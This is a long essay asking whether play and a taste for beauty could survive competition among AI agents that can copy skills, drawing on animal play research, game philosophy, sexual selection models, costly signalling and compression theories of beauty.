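Burghardt's five criteria define play as behaviour that does not fully serve its normal function and that a healthy, relaxed animal repeats for its own sake. Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, value the criteria because they rely less on an observer's intuition. Young cockroaches go through the motions of fighting without the usual results. Researchers have not counted this as play, though almost everyone would if two kittens did it. Some of the criteria are still hard to apply, because adults in some species benefit immediately from playing and mild stress can make animals play more.

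In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined a narrower activity, playing a game, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there. The rules forbid this and require a slower, less reliable method, which the golfer accepts because there would be no golf without it. On this account, a game needs a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, rules that exclude more efficient ways of reaching it, and players who accept those rules in order to play.

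Play and games don't always occur together. A kitten chasing a leaf plays without rules, and a professional golfer who follows the rules only for the money may be in a game without playing. *Play* (Schulz, 2025) comes close to covering both cases by describing play as the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs. Those costs are hard to explain if selection keeps only what is useful.

### What play costs and what it brings

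Play seems to use little energy, at most about 9% of a kitten's daily total, but it can be dangerous. The biologist Robert Harcourt watched sea lions hunt South American fur seal pups in Peru, and more than 80% of the pups they killed had been playing in shallow water.

Play can also slow an animal's growth. In *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) used photographs to measure how fast 17 infants grew among wild Assamese macaques, a monkey of southern Asia. Infants that ran, jumped and climbed more in play acquired motor skills sooner but grew less. Even when food was only moderately short, play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth. Males played more than females, learned faster and grew more slowly, and the difference in size lasted until the age at which females mature.

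Play gave the macaques skills, and it may help young brown bears survive. Fagen and Fagen (2009), in *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, followed young bears at Pack Creek in Alaska from 1985 to 1994 and found that those that played more were more likely to reach independence. The bears' condition, litter size, salmon supply and differences between mothers did not fully explain the link. But researchers can't control how much wild cubs play, so some unmeasured advantage could make a cub both more playful and more likely to survive.

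Meerkats gave the opposite result. Lynda Sharpe studied 45 pups from eight litters in the Kalahari. Meerkats play for about 3% of the day, which uses energy that pups need for growth. Larger pups become better foragers and are more likely to become dominant and breed. In *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007), Sharpe describes a pup called Mimi that played twice as much as her littermate Elf but attacked the others just as often. Pairs that had just played together were as likely as other pairs to fight over food within the next ten minutes. Bandit, who played little, became the group's most dedicated babysitter.

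Play fighting did not improve real fighting either. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, reports that meerkats that won the dominant breeding position had played no more often or successfully than the littermates they defeated. She argues that fighting skill and group harmony matter so much to meerkats that they would surely use play to improve both if it worked, and that play is therefore unlikely to improve either in any mammal. She thinks play most likely promotes the growth of the cerebral cortex.

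Her results are strong evidence about meerkats, but they shouldn't be extended to all mammals, because play fighting differs between species. Young rats compete to reach the nape of each other's neck, which Pellis and Pellis think is probably poor training for combat. Some other species use the same tactics in play as in serious fights and hold back only once they have the advantage, so they might well learn to fight by playing. Playing with other young rats improves a rat's attention, short-term memory and control of emotion. House mice that play more seem to be less resilient as adults, but mice mostly run and jump in play, while rats mostly wrestle.

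The claim that selection keeps play for practice is therefore too broad. It fits the macaques well and orangutans fairly well. According to *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, orangutans give up nearly all solitary play around weaning, but keep playing with objects for longer at a site where feeding takes more complex techniques, including tool use. The claim does not fit meerkats' play fighting or, given Caro's findings, cats' play with objects. Practice may still bring benefits too small and too delayed for a field study to detect, but that would not show that those benefits sustain play.

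### Why an animal would not just practise

Even where play does train a skill, an animal could presumably learn more from doing the serious thing. The ethologist Caroline Loizos objected long ago that an animal need not play in order to practise. Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, looked for conditions in which playing would still be the best choice. Their simulated animal has 200 periods in which to forage, play or rest before it matures, and its parent feeds it for the first 50. It must end with at least 150 units of energy, and in one version of the model a skill then improves its chance of breeding. In that version, each choice has these effects in a single period:

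| Activity | Energy used | Chance of improving the skill | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2, with a 70% chance of finding 5 | 80% | 0.2% |
| Play | 3 | 50% | 0.02% |
| Rest | 1 | none | 0.01% |

In Mallpress and Špinka's model, play uses the most energy and teaches less than foraging. They worked backwards from the last period to find the animal's best choice in every situation, and the best life still included a good deal of play. The animal foraged first, began to play around period 25 and played more as its energy reserves grew. Play was worthwhile because it was ten times safer than foraging, and it remained worthwhile when the chance of learning from it fell to 5%. But it took up less than 5% of the animal's life once it was more than half as dangerous as foraging, as it may well be for fur seal pups.

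In the basic version of the model, energy beyond the required 150 units is worth nothing. When Mallpress and Špinka let extra energy raise the animal's final score, play became very rare because foraging was nearly always the better choice. Play in the model therefore depended on a limit beyond which more resources did not help. An agent that could turn any surplus into more copies of itself would have no such limit.

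The model does not fully answer Loizos. Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge that "play" in it could just as well mean drills. It explains why a young animal would choose a safe and inferior form of training, but not why that training should be fun or take such extravagant forms.

### Play from surplus

Play may have begun with no use. Burghardt argues in *The Genesis of Animal Play* that play is not always beneficial and develops only in particular conditions. Under his surplus-resource theory, as Pellis and Pellis explain it, play appears when animals have plenty of food and energy, some protection, a long youth and enough brainpower to get bored. Young mammals often meet these conditions because their mothers feed and guard them. If part of the play later turns out to help, selection can make that part more frequent or more elaborate.

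Animals play more when they are better fed, as the theory predicts. Wild meerkats that received extra food more than doubled their rate of play, mainly because they had more energy rather than more free time. Clapham and Kitchin (2016), in *Social play in wild brown bears of varying age-sex class*, recorded bears from different litters playing together while food was abundant. According to *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*, less food led to less play and slower learning in the macaques.

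But play slowed the macaques' growth, and Berghänel and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the idea that play uses only spare energy. Burghardt's account of how play begins is compatible with this finding, because selection may since have made the benefits of macaques' play outweigh the slower growth. The two theories answer different questions, as Tinbergen's scheme allows.

Useless play can even spread among competitors. In a computer model by Auerbach and colleagues, which Mallpress and Špinka discuss, some animals occasionally played when they could have rested, with no direct benefit. The habit still took hold in a small part of the population, though the reason is hardly reassuring. The players wasted a limited resource by using it up faster, and the others suffered.

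If play comes from surplus, its survival depends less on its usefulness than on slack, the resources an agent can spend without falling behind its rivals. Copying skills would threaten play that survives because it trains the young, but it would not directly threaten play that comes from surplus.

### The robot cat

Gwern argues against play in machines in a comment under Soares's post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. A kitten trips over its paws while learning to pounce, and an adult that hunted so badly would starve. Each kitten has to learn for itself because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into its skull, and the genome cannot hold everything an adult cat has learned. Gwern regards this limit as an accident of biology. A robot cat's skill is stored in its network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its makers can load the same weights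 into every new body.

No two bodies are alike, so the new cat would still have to adjust. Gwern proposes training the network in simulations that are never the same twice, so that it learns to adapt quickly to whatever legs it has. A real body is then just one more variation. Robot hands and football-playing robots trained this way adapt to the real world within seconds, whereas a newborn kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent hunter. Robot cats could also pool their experience.

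Copying clearly reduces the practice needed per robot. If a network needs 10,000 hours of practice and its makers load the result into a million robots, that is 36 seconds per robot. Even the network that does the practising has no special need to play, because it can attempt the serious task in simulation from the start. Simulation gives it the safety that made play worthwhile for the animal Mallpress and Špinka describe.

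Cats are an awkward example of play as practice, because their play with objects seems to do little to help them hunt. A robot cat with a copied skill still has no use for practice, whether or not real kittens get any from playing. But Gwern also makes the stronger claim that a kitten needs to play only because it cannot inherit a trained brain. That claim is false if play does anything for kittens besides giving them practice.

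### New situations and other players

An agent can copy a skill only if another agent already has it. Marek Špinka and others have suggested that animals learn to cope with surprise in general by stumbling, falling and getting pinned down in the safety of play. The rats fit this idea, since a young rat repeatedly loses and regains control of its own body and its partner's movements when it wrestles.

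Gwern's varied simulations also train for the unexpected, and copying a network also copies the resulting adaptability, like any other skill. But a simulation varies only what its makers thought to vary, such as the weight of a leg. If a million robot cats start with copies of the same network and meet something outside that range, they will probably all fail in the same way. A population whose members had tried odd things for no particular reason might include one that knew what to do.

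Human play may help here because so much of it consists of inventing problems. Schulz points out that it is hard to be sure an eight-year-old chasing a pretend monster around the kitchen is achieving anything valuable. She speculates that such play is rewarding because it supports thinking, since even a silly problem gives people something to make plans and form hypotheses about. A useful habit of inventing problems might survive among agents that copy everything else. But an agent that could predict which problems would teach it something would do better to invent only those, and competition could then eliminate play like the monster chase.

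Play's part in social life looks harder to copy, because an agent cannot have learned how a particular stranger behaves before meeting them. Pellis and Pellis note that an animal that tries to dominate a play fight completely soon loses its partner, so players have to watch each other and adjust. *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes* cites research finding that wild chimpanzees that engage in social play also tend to reach certain stages of development earlier, such as grooming others outside the family.

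But the evidence that play creates bonds is weak. Schulz reports that time spent playing in youth is not associated with less aggression or more cohesion in wallabies, rats, meerkats or monkeys. AI agents might also have quicker ways to get to know one another. Two copies of one agent share a past, and an agent whose code can be inspected can show a partner what it will do. Agents that hide their workings from each other would have more reason to start with low-stakes encounters, in which either could learn how the other handles an advantage. Whether these encounters would be play depends on why the agents took part.

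### Practice against a copy

AI developers use the word "play" for a training method called self-play, in which a program competes against copies of itself. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, began by choosing chess moves at random and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found better moves, which the network was then trained to suggest itself. Because the opponent improved at the same rate, the games stayed hard enough to learn from. The designers also added randomness during training so that AlphaZero would try moves it would otherwise have ignored.

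This is excellent practice, but it does not require play in either of the senses above. By Burghardt's criteria, play differs from the serious version of a behaviour and does not fully serve its function. AlphaZero's training games had the same rules and goal as its matches, and their only function was to improve the network. AlphaZero also did not accept unnecessary obstacles, because the rules of chess were a fixed part of the world in which it had to succeed. A human player could put a bishop anywhere but agrees to move it only diagonally, whereas AlphaZero had no other way to move it.

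Schulz mentions researchers who build agents that come closer. These "autotelic" agents set their own goals and learn to reach them, and the researchers hope that machines that play will become more robust and flexible. Such an agent might invent a task that nobody needs done. If its designers reward this only because it makes the agent better at useful tasks, the drive is instrumentalized from their point of view, but as with the kitten, that does not settle what the agent itself is pursuing.

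### Wanting the struggle

Under Suits's definition, game players accept unnecessary obstacles because they want to overcome them. That motive would be missing if only efficient practice remained. Practice can also include unnecessary obstacles, but as a means to something else. A runner who trains in a weighted vest makes running harder than it needs to be in order to get stronger, and would drop the vest for anything that worked better.

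The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen develops this point in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes achievement play, in which people want the win or what it brings, from striving play, in which they take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Friends may fight hard over a board game all evening and not care the next morning who won. But while they play, they have to want to win, or there is no struggle to enjoy. Nguyen's evidence includes what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, where falling over is the best part but is only fun if the players are trying to stay up.

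Railton's tennis player learned to love the game because it helped him win. A striving player does the reverse, and tries to win because it makes for a better game. Both have two layers of motive, and an agent that only practised could have them as well, since it might adopt the goal of beating its own copy in order to improve. The capacity to take up a goal and put it down again is useful and could easily survive competition. (Nguyen worries elsewhere about people who cannot put the goal down.)

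Achievement players and striving players respond differently to shortcuts. A pianist who plays scales only for practice would gladly take a pill that gave the same fluency overnight, but someone who enjoys crosswords does not want the answers already printed in the grid. Copying a trained network is much like taking the pill. It gives an achievement player nearly everything they want, but it removes the struggle that a striving player wants, at least for that skill at that level.

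Striving players might still accept some copied skills, because a copied skill can move the struggle to a higher level. Noughts and crosses is dull for adults because they know how to force a draw, but a beginner who woke up with a grandmaster's skill at chess would find harder and perhaps better games to play. An agent that wanted more of a struggle could also give itself a handicap. Humans similarly went on playing chess after computers became unbeatable, though anyone who just wants the best move can now get it from a phone.

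This account of the loss fits games better than animal play. A leaping lamb has no goal to adopt and no rule to accept. If robot lambs never leapt, the world would lose whatever the leaping is like for the lamb, and Suits and Nguyen have little to say about how much that is worth. The loss is easier to state for games, where an agent limited to efficient practice would never again choose a longer way of doing something because it liked doing it that way.

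Suits thought that people could fill their lives with activities they chose. He imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need immediately, and argued that its people would have nothing left to do but play games. Competing agents with equally good machines would not have this leisure, because their rivals would take every shortcut. Each game they played would have to benefit them enough to make up for the ground they lost by playing it.

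## Aesthetic taste as signal, social bond and guide to discovery

An agent that copies a trained network gets the skill without the practice, but it still has to decide whom to join, whom to trust and which ideas to work on. A taste for beauty may have helped humans with all three, and it seems to guide many other animals' choice of mate. Competing AI agents might keep a sense of beauty for similar purposes, unless another method worked as well and used fewer resources.

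### Why females might prefer long tails

A peacock's tail makes survival harder but attracts peahens. Mead and Arnold, in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (2004), regard it as settled that such ornaments exist because females prefer males that have them. Biologists still disagree about why females have these preferences.

In 1915 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed an explanation that does not require the ornament to be good for anything. Suppose that some females, for whatever reason, prefer males with long tails. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers. The sons grow long tails and carry the preference without using it. When they attract more mates than other males, they pass on both sets of genes. The preference therefore spreads along with the tail, and as more females share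 it, a long tail becomes an even greater advantage. Fisher thought that the tail and the preference could drive each other at an ever-increasing speed, a process biologists now call runaway selection.

Fisher gave no equations, and many biologists doubted the idea until the 1980s. *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012) describes the two models that changed this. In Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model, one gene gives males an ornament and another makes females prefer it. Suppose the ornament reduces a male's chance of survival by 20%, and a choosy female is three times as likely to pick an ornamented male as a plain one when both are equally common. By Kirkpatrick's equations, a rare ornament spreads only if more than 12.5% of females are choosy. If more than 30% are choosy, every male ends up with it. Between 12.5% and 30%, the population settles on a mixture in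 which ornamented males gain exactly as much from extra matings as they lose through early death.

Russell Lande's model of 1981 treats the ornament and the preference as matters of degree, like height. In each generation, the average ornament t and the average preference p change by

Δt = ½ G β

Δp = ½ B β

- β is the net force of selection on the ornament, which combines the matings it brings with the survival it costs.
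- G is the amount of genetic variation in the ornament.
- B measures how strongly genes for the ornament and genes for the preference occur together.
- The ½ appears because only males grow the ornament and only females act on the preference.

The preference changes only because its genes occur together with genes for a trait that selection is changing. Whether the process runs away depends on B/G, the amount by which the preference rises for each unit of ornament. Suppose each extra centimetre of tail requires another 0.5 units of preference to offset the added danger. If the preference rises by 0.3 units per centimetre, it doesn't fully offset that danger, and the tail stops growing once gains and losses balance. If the preference rises by 0.7 units, each centimetre gives long-tailed males a bigger advantage, and the tail grows faster and faster.

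Mead and Arnold think the stable outcome may be more common in nature, because it needs less extreme values. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013) point out in *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* that even a runaway would eventually stop, because the burden of an enormous ornament would rise too steeply.

In these equations, p is only a tendency to mate with some males rather than others, so a female need not enjoy what she sees. Choosing a long-tailed mate brings her more grandchildren only because females in the next generation will also prefer long tails.

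### When choosing has a cost

Both models assume that choosing a mate does not harm a female's survival or reproduction. But searching for a mate can expose her to predators, and a fussy female may end up without a mate. When the models include even a slight disadvantage to choosing, the preference and the ornament both disappear. This happens because ornamented and plain males leave equally many offspring at equilibrium. A female gains nothing by picking one over the other, so any disadvantage to choosing leaves her worse off than a female who mates at random.

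In 1991 Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee found a condition under which a costly preference can last. An elaborate ornament depends on many genes, and random mutations are more likely to spoil it than to improve it. If mutation shortens the average tail by u in each generation, the equations become

Δt = ½ (G βₜ + B βₚ) − u

Δp = ½ (B βₜ + H βₚ)

Here βₜ is the force of selection on the ornament, βₚ is the force that the cost of choosing exerts on the preference, and H is the amount of genetic variation in the preference. The population stays as it is only when both changes are zero. If a preference of strength p costs a female bp², this happens at

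p = uB / [b(GH − B²)]

Mutation keeps tails slightly shorter than they would be at the point of balance. Long-tailed males therefore always have some advantage left, and females who seek them out gain from it through their sons. The preference settles where this gain equals the fitness they lose by choosing. For example, if G and H are both 1, B is 0.2, u is 0.01 and b is 0.001, the preference settles at about 2.1 and reduces each female's fitness by about 0.4%. Doubling b halves the preference. Without the bias in mutation, u is zero and the preference, p, is also zero.

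According to Kuijper and colleagues, a steady arrival of males with smaller ornaments from elsewhere can, like mutation, sustain a preference that reduces female fitness, and when the reductions in fitness are small enough, ornament and preference may rise and fall in endless cycles. *Evolution of female multiple mating* supports the result about mutation with simulations. When many genes affected each trait, a strong mutation bias against the male trait raised the level at which such a preference settled.

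AI agents might lack this protection. Bostrom expects that digital minds could check every copy against the original and reduce copying errors to almost nothing. Then u would be close to zero, and a taste that put its holder at a disadvantage and needed those errors to persist would disappear. Such a taste would last only if something else kept spoiling the displays, such as an environment that changed faster than the displays could adapt.

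### Does beauty indicate quality?

Richard Prum, a Yale ornithologist, believes that Fisher's process explains much of the beauty in nature, and that many ornaments carry no information about a male's health, strength or genes. He calls this idea "Beauty Happens" and wants biologists to treat it as their null model, the explanation they assume until evidence rules it out. Its main rival is the good-genes theory, according to which females prefer ornaments because males that have them father healthier offspring.

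One objection to Prum, which National Geographic reports, is that many displays are such a burden that they must bring some major benefit. His defenders can answer that males in Kirkpatrick and Lande's models evolve seriously burdensome ornaments because attractive males still leave more offspring. But this answer addresses only the burden on males. The burden that choosing places on females is a harder problem, since even a slight disadvantage to choosy females removes the preference from those same models unless mutation or migration keeps restoring the differences among males.

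Other critics object to the standard of proof. One scientist called it "methodologically wicked" to accept a runaway explanation without a great deal of evidence. Making the runaway explanation the null model would not remove this difficulty. A study that finds no link between tail length and health may have included too few birds or measured the wrong aspect of health, so its result would be weak evidence that the tail carries no information. The biologist Jerry Coyne writes that Prum's book has more problems than merits in *A new review (and critique) of Richard Prum’s book on sexual selection* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018).

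The good-genes theory also has a weakness, because it depends on three links. A female's preference has to pick out the ornament, the ornament has to reflect the male's genes, and those genes have to improve her offspring's chances. If any link is weak, the benefit is small. Many biologists have concluded that such indirect benefits are usually weaker than the direct benefits and harms of choosing. *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference is likely to be weaker than direct selection* traces this view to a theoretical paper that Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton published in 1997, and reconsiders its reasoning. Measurements could settle more than further models, but in 2004 Mead and Arnold found almost no data on how strongly selection acts on preferences directly. They also consider it a mistake to treat the two theories as alternatives, because if an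 ornament indicates good genes, Fisher's process is almost certainly operating too.

A preference can begin without any benefit. Animals' senses evolved mostly for tasks other than choosing mates, such as finding food, and they respond to some shapes and colours more than others. Kuijper and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers evolved neural networks to mimic a simple sensory system, and the networks often came to prefer symmetrical mates as a by-product. It is less clear whether such a preference would last once it led females to choose badly.

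Even an arbitrary taste seems to favour exaggeration. In Fisher's process, females could come to prefer unusually short tails as easily as long ones. But when Tazzyman and colleagues reviewed 148 articles on 97 species, they found 40 species in which females judged males by some part of the body, and in 34 of these the females clearly preferred a more exaggerated version. They tested three explanations in a mathematical model. Making small ornaments more harmful to the males that bore them, or to the females that preferred them, did not reliably explain the pattern. Making large ornaments easier to perceive did, because the runaway process could then only produce larger ornaments. Agents that exchanged data directly could read a small signal as easily as a large one, so they would not have this reason to exaggerate their displays.

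If Prum is right, many tastes serve no function that a measuring instrument could take over, but they could be lost if being choosy makes animals even slightly less likely to survive or reproduce. If his critics are right, the benefits of finding a good mate protect a taste only until there is a better way to measure a mate's quality.

### The price of being believed

A costly signal is a display that others believe because agents without the displayed quality could not manage it. Tazzyman and colleagues explain that the display must burden low-quality individuals more than high-quality ones, so a heavy burden alone is not enough.

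Suppose that strong and weak agents look alike, and that being accepted as a partner is worth 10 units to either. An hour of singing uses up 3 units for a strong agent and 5 for a weak one. If partners accept anyone who sings for h hours, only the strong will sing as long as

3h < 10 < 5h.

This holds for any singing time between 2 hours and 3 hours 20 minutes. At two and a half hours, a strong agent uses 7.5 units and has a net gain of 2.5, while a weak agent would use 12.5 and have a net loss of 2.5. Weak agents therefore stay silent, which gives partners good reason to believe that the singers are strong.

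A strong agent needs to sing for just over two hours to deter its weak rivals, losing about 6 units, and selection would trim any singing beyond that. If the weak agents improved until they lost only 4 units per hour, the strong would have to sing for just over two and a half hours. The longest displays should therefore occur where the weak can almost keep up. If both kinds lost 3 units per hour, no length of song would distinguish them, and partners would stop listening.

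The condition is not specific to music. Carrying a heavy stone would work just as well if it were equally demanding, and the partners would need only a clock to judge it, not an ear for melody. A taste for good singing might help them if skill were harder to fake than endurance, but a program that counted wrong notes could judge that skill without taste.

### When an audit replaces the song

Bostrom considers the hope that advanced agents would keep play, or even consciousness, because they are hard-to-fake signals. He finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons for doubt.

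Many of the showiest displays in nature come from sexual selection, but advanced agents may reproduce by copying themselves. A copy inherits everything from one parent, so there is no mate to attract and no mixing of one parent's showy traits with the other's taste for them. This is a strong reason to doubt that sexual selection would produce such displays in agents that only make copies. The doubt would be weaker if agents built their successors by combining parts from partners they had chosen, because a preference for certain features could then spread together with those features, much as in Fisher's process.

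Agents may also find more efficient ways to show what they are like. Bostrom observes that lenders already trust bank statements and ownership certificates more than designer suits and Rolex watches. In future, auditors might inspect an agent directly and certify that it has a particular quality. The certificate would still be hard to fake, but an honest agent could get one using far fewer resources than a display would take.

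In the example, suppose an audit uses 1 unit and always gives the right answer. A strong agent that takes the audit keeps 9 of the 10 units, while one that sings keeps about 4. The audit replaces the song whenever it uses less than the 6 units that singing does. An agent that took the audit and still sang for two hours because it loved singing would keep only 3 units, a third of what its silent rivals would have.

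A real audit would make mistakes. If it passed weak agents 20% of the time, a weak agent would gain 2 units on average by applying and pay only 1, so many weak agents would apply. Raising the fee to 3 units would deter them and still leave strong agents with 7. The fee itself would then be a costly signal, because weak agents would usually pay it and fail, but it wouldn't produce a song.

The song would be more likely to survive where an inspection exposes too much. If a strong agent had to reveal secrets worth 7 units to an auditor, it would lose 8 units in total from the audit, which is more than it would lose by singing. Rivals that distrusted every available auditor might also keep singing. So displays could survive audits, but only where inspection was difficult, risky or inaccurate.

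Bostrom remains doubtful because many costly signals are worthless in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Such destruction may meet the condition for a costly signal very well, since a poor chief could not afford it. Bostrom thinks that humour, music and poetry plausibly make life better apart from any social benefit, but he doubts that expensive fashions or the posturing that leads to gang violence do. He leaves open whether the signals of future agents would have value in themselves.

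The costly-signal condition gives no reason to expect signals to be beautiful, like a nightingale's song. If singing and burning fuel separate strong agents from weak ones equally well, selection favours whichever uses fewer of the strong agents' resources. Beauty would affect which one is favoured only if it reduced that resource use or drew a larger audience.

### Music as bond or signal

People sing together in many settings that have little to do with courtship, including worship, work, war and putting babies to sleep. In 2021 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two rival explanations for this side by side.

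Patrick Savage and colleagues argued that music evolved, through genes and culture together, because it bonds people. A steady beat lets people predict each other's movements and join in, and moving or singing in time is rewarding. Several experiments fit this account. Fourteen-month-old babies who had bounced in time with an adult were more likely to help her pick up things she had dropped. Adults who joined new singing classes grew close to their classmates faster than people in craft or creative writing classes, although the other classes had caught up after seven months.

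Samuel Mehr and colleagues objected that this does not explain why people would need music to bond. If close bonds are useful, selection could have made people form them without spending hours singing. They proposed that music began as a credible signal in two settings. A group that keeps time together shows potential allies and enemies that its members have practised and can act together. A parent who sings to a baby shows that they are nearby, awake and paying attention. In support, listeners who heard a badly synchronised version of a recording judged the performers to be a less united group. People in many countries can also recognise lullabies from societies they know nothing about, and babies relax when they hear them in foreign languages.

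Most of this evidence shows what music does now, and more than one evolutionary history could have produced those effects. A lullaby might calm a baby because it proves that the parent is paying attention, or just because slow, quiet, repetitive sounds are calming. The singing classes suggest that people bond faster with music but can also bond without it. The signalling and bonding accounts may both be partly true, since the rehearsals that bring a group together also prepare it to impress its neighbours.

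Probably neither use needs beauty. People who just tap or walk in time with each other tend to like and help each other more, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the beat, though some researchers suspect that expectations explain part of it. The quality of a performance may matter more for signalling, because it reflects how long the group has practised. But a reliable record of what a group had done together would be better evidence than a concert, and AI agents could keep such records automatically. Engineers already make servers send each other a regular "heartbeat" message to show that they are still running, much as a lullaby may show a baby that someone is there.

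If Anyone Builds It mentions that musical taste also helps people make valuable mnemonics. A rhyme about the lengths of the months helps someone with a human memory remember them, but an agent with an exact memory would have no use for it.

### Beauty as a short description

Beauty might be harder to replace when it is useful for discovery. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since 1990 that science, art and humour all come from a single drive to find new patterns. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes an agent that keeps a record of everything it has seen and done, and a model that helps it shorten its description of that record. Any regularity in the record allows a shorter description. For example, a film takes up less space if a computer stores only the differences between one frame and the next.

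The agent's intrinsic reward is for learning progress, the usual remedy for the noisy-television problem, and Schmidhuber measures that progress in bits:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits it takes to store the history using a given model, including the bits for the model itself. Both models describe the same history, so the reward measures only what the agent has learned. If a new song takes up 1,000 bits at first and 700 once the listener has noticed how the verses repeat, the reward is 300. A second hearing might reduce the total to 690, for a reward of 10, and after that the song is boring.

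In other papers Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to an observer is the one they can describe most briefly, and the most interesting is the one whose description is getting shorter fastest. A familiar melody can therefore remain beautiful after it stops being interesting.

Schmidhuber applies the same idea to jokes. His example is the joke that four big F's drive all living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so it takes extra bits to store. Readers laugh when they see how it relates to the word they expected, which makes the description shorter again. Physics shortens descriptions on a larger scale. Newton's law of gravity replaces long lists of observations of falling objects with a short rule, and Einstein's theory shortened the description further by accounting for deviations from Newton's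 predictions.

An advantage of Schmidhuber's theory is that it treats beauty as dependent on the observer. Earlier attempts to explain beauty with information theory looked for an ideal mixture of order and surprise, which the philosopher Max Bense put at about 37%. Schmidhuber's theory predicts that a song can delight one person and bore another who has heard it 20 times that day, which no fixed figure can explain.

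The evidence that human taste works this way is thin. Schmidhuber cites research from 2005 in which a method he had helped develop a decade earlier explained some patterns in people's gaze better than certain other methods did. But people look at many things they do not find beautiful. His account of music and art is informal, and some familiar facts fit it badly. People return for decades to pieces they know by heart, and they learn useful regularities in tax law without finding them beautiful. A blank canvas is extremely easy to describe, yet few people would call it the most beautiful picture in a gallery. Schmidhuber can say that we should compare it only with other blank canvases, but then he needs to explain which things are comparable.

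The theory is more convincing as an account of a useful drive. A model that describes the past concisely often predicts the future well, so an agent that enjoys compressing its experience will learn things it can use later. Schmidhuber grants that one can always design a world in which such a drive does harm, but he assumes that it is useful in ours. He argues that the reward may have evolved because it helped organisms survive but is now independent of survival, and he calls a reward intrinsic only if it is independent in this way.

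### Beauty as a guide in mathematics

Mathematicians often say that a sense of beauty guides their research. Henri Poincaré proposed in 1908 that a mathematician's unconscious mind tries out a huge number of combinations of ideas, nearly all of them useless. In his account, an aesthetic sense lets only the harmonious combinations reach consciousness, and these tend to be the fruitful ones. He thought that nobody without this sense could be a real discoverer.

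On this explanation, taste is useful because mathematicians can't check every possible line of argument and need a quick way to judge which are promising before knowing where they lead. If elegant ideas tend to connect many facts, a liking for elegance would save a great deal of work.

But taste is a fallible guide to discovery. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the distances between the six known planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their orbits. He found the scheme magnificent, but it was wrong. He later discovered that the planets move in ellipses, which at the time seemed less perfect than circles. We also hear more about the beautiful ideas that succeeded than about those that led nowhere, which makes beauty look more reliable than it is.

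It is also uncertain what mathematicians respond to when they call a proof beautiful. In a 2015 study by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, mathematicians each thought of a proof and rated how well a long list of adjectives described it. Ratings of beauty were almost unrelated to ratings of simplicity. This counts against explaining mathematical beauty as brevity alone, though a proof that seems intricate could still greatly shorten a mathematician's description of everything else.

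A program can do the sorting without anything like Poincaré's delight. A network like the one that evaluated chess positions for AlphaZero could score half-finished proofs by how often similar proofs had succeeded. These scores might closely match human judgements of elegance, or they might be high for arguments that people find ugly.

A program trained this way could still end up with tastes of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with 200 different desires, including one for a kind of symmetry that humans would not recognise and another for code that uses memory elegantly. The desire for elegant code once helped the AI towards some other goal, and training fixed it in place before the AI outgrew the need for it. An AI's sense of beauty could therefore outlast its use, like the desires in Yudkowsky's godshatter, though few of the AI's favourite things might seem beautiful to us. That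 sense of beauty would also be at risk if rival AIs without it proved theorems faster.

### A taste that fits its use exactly

If competition refined an agent's taste until the agent liked exactly those ideas that would prove useful, it might seem to have no taste left, only skill at spotting useful ideas. Immanuel Kant gave a reason for this view when he argued that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that it does not depend on wanting anything from the object.

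Two wine tasters might both enjoy exactly the wines that will later sell for the highest prices. One responds to flavour, and by luck or training she likes what buyers will want. The other responds to signs of a high price, such as a famous vineyard. If the market for wine collapsed, the first would enjoy the same bottles as before, while the second would lose interest. Only the first has taste, although both tasters' preferences match the market equally well. A preference can therefore match what is useful perfectly and still be taste, provided the agent responds to the object's own qualities rather than to its expected use.

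But people learn to love new kinds of music partly by listening to music they get nothing from yet. A taste that perfectly fit what is useful could not develop this way, and it would fail the test of still extending to objects that bring no benefit. The first wine taster might enjoy every glass as much as anyone but never discover an unfashionable wine.

How closely selection could fit a taste to its use depends on the use. A display has to separate strong agents from weak ones, which is fairly easy to check, so selection could narrow a taste for song to a taste for any two-hour performance that weak agents cannot manage. In Fisher's process, the only thing to fit is the taste of others, so a perfectly fitted agent would like whatever others like. The fit can be loosest when taste guides discovery, because the benefits of an idea may appear only long afterwards. Mathematicians studied prime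 numbers for some two thousand years before anyone used them to protect secret messages. As with curiosity, the taste would be unnecessary for an agent that could foresee such uses. Other agents might do well to follow it, and would spend much of their time on beautiful problems that never proved useful.

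## Benefits that come only to those who do not seek them

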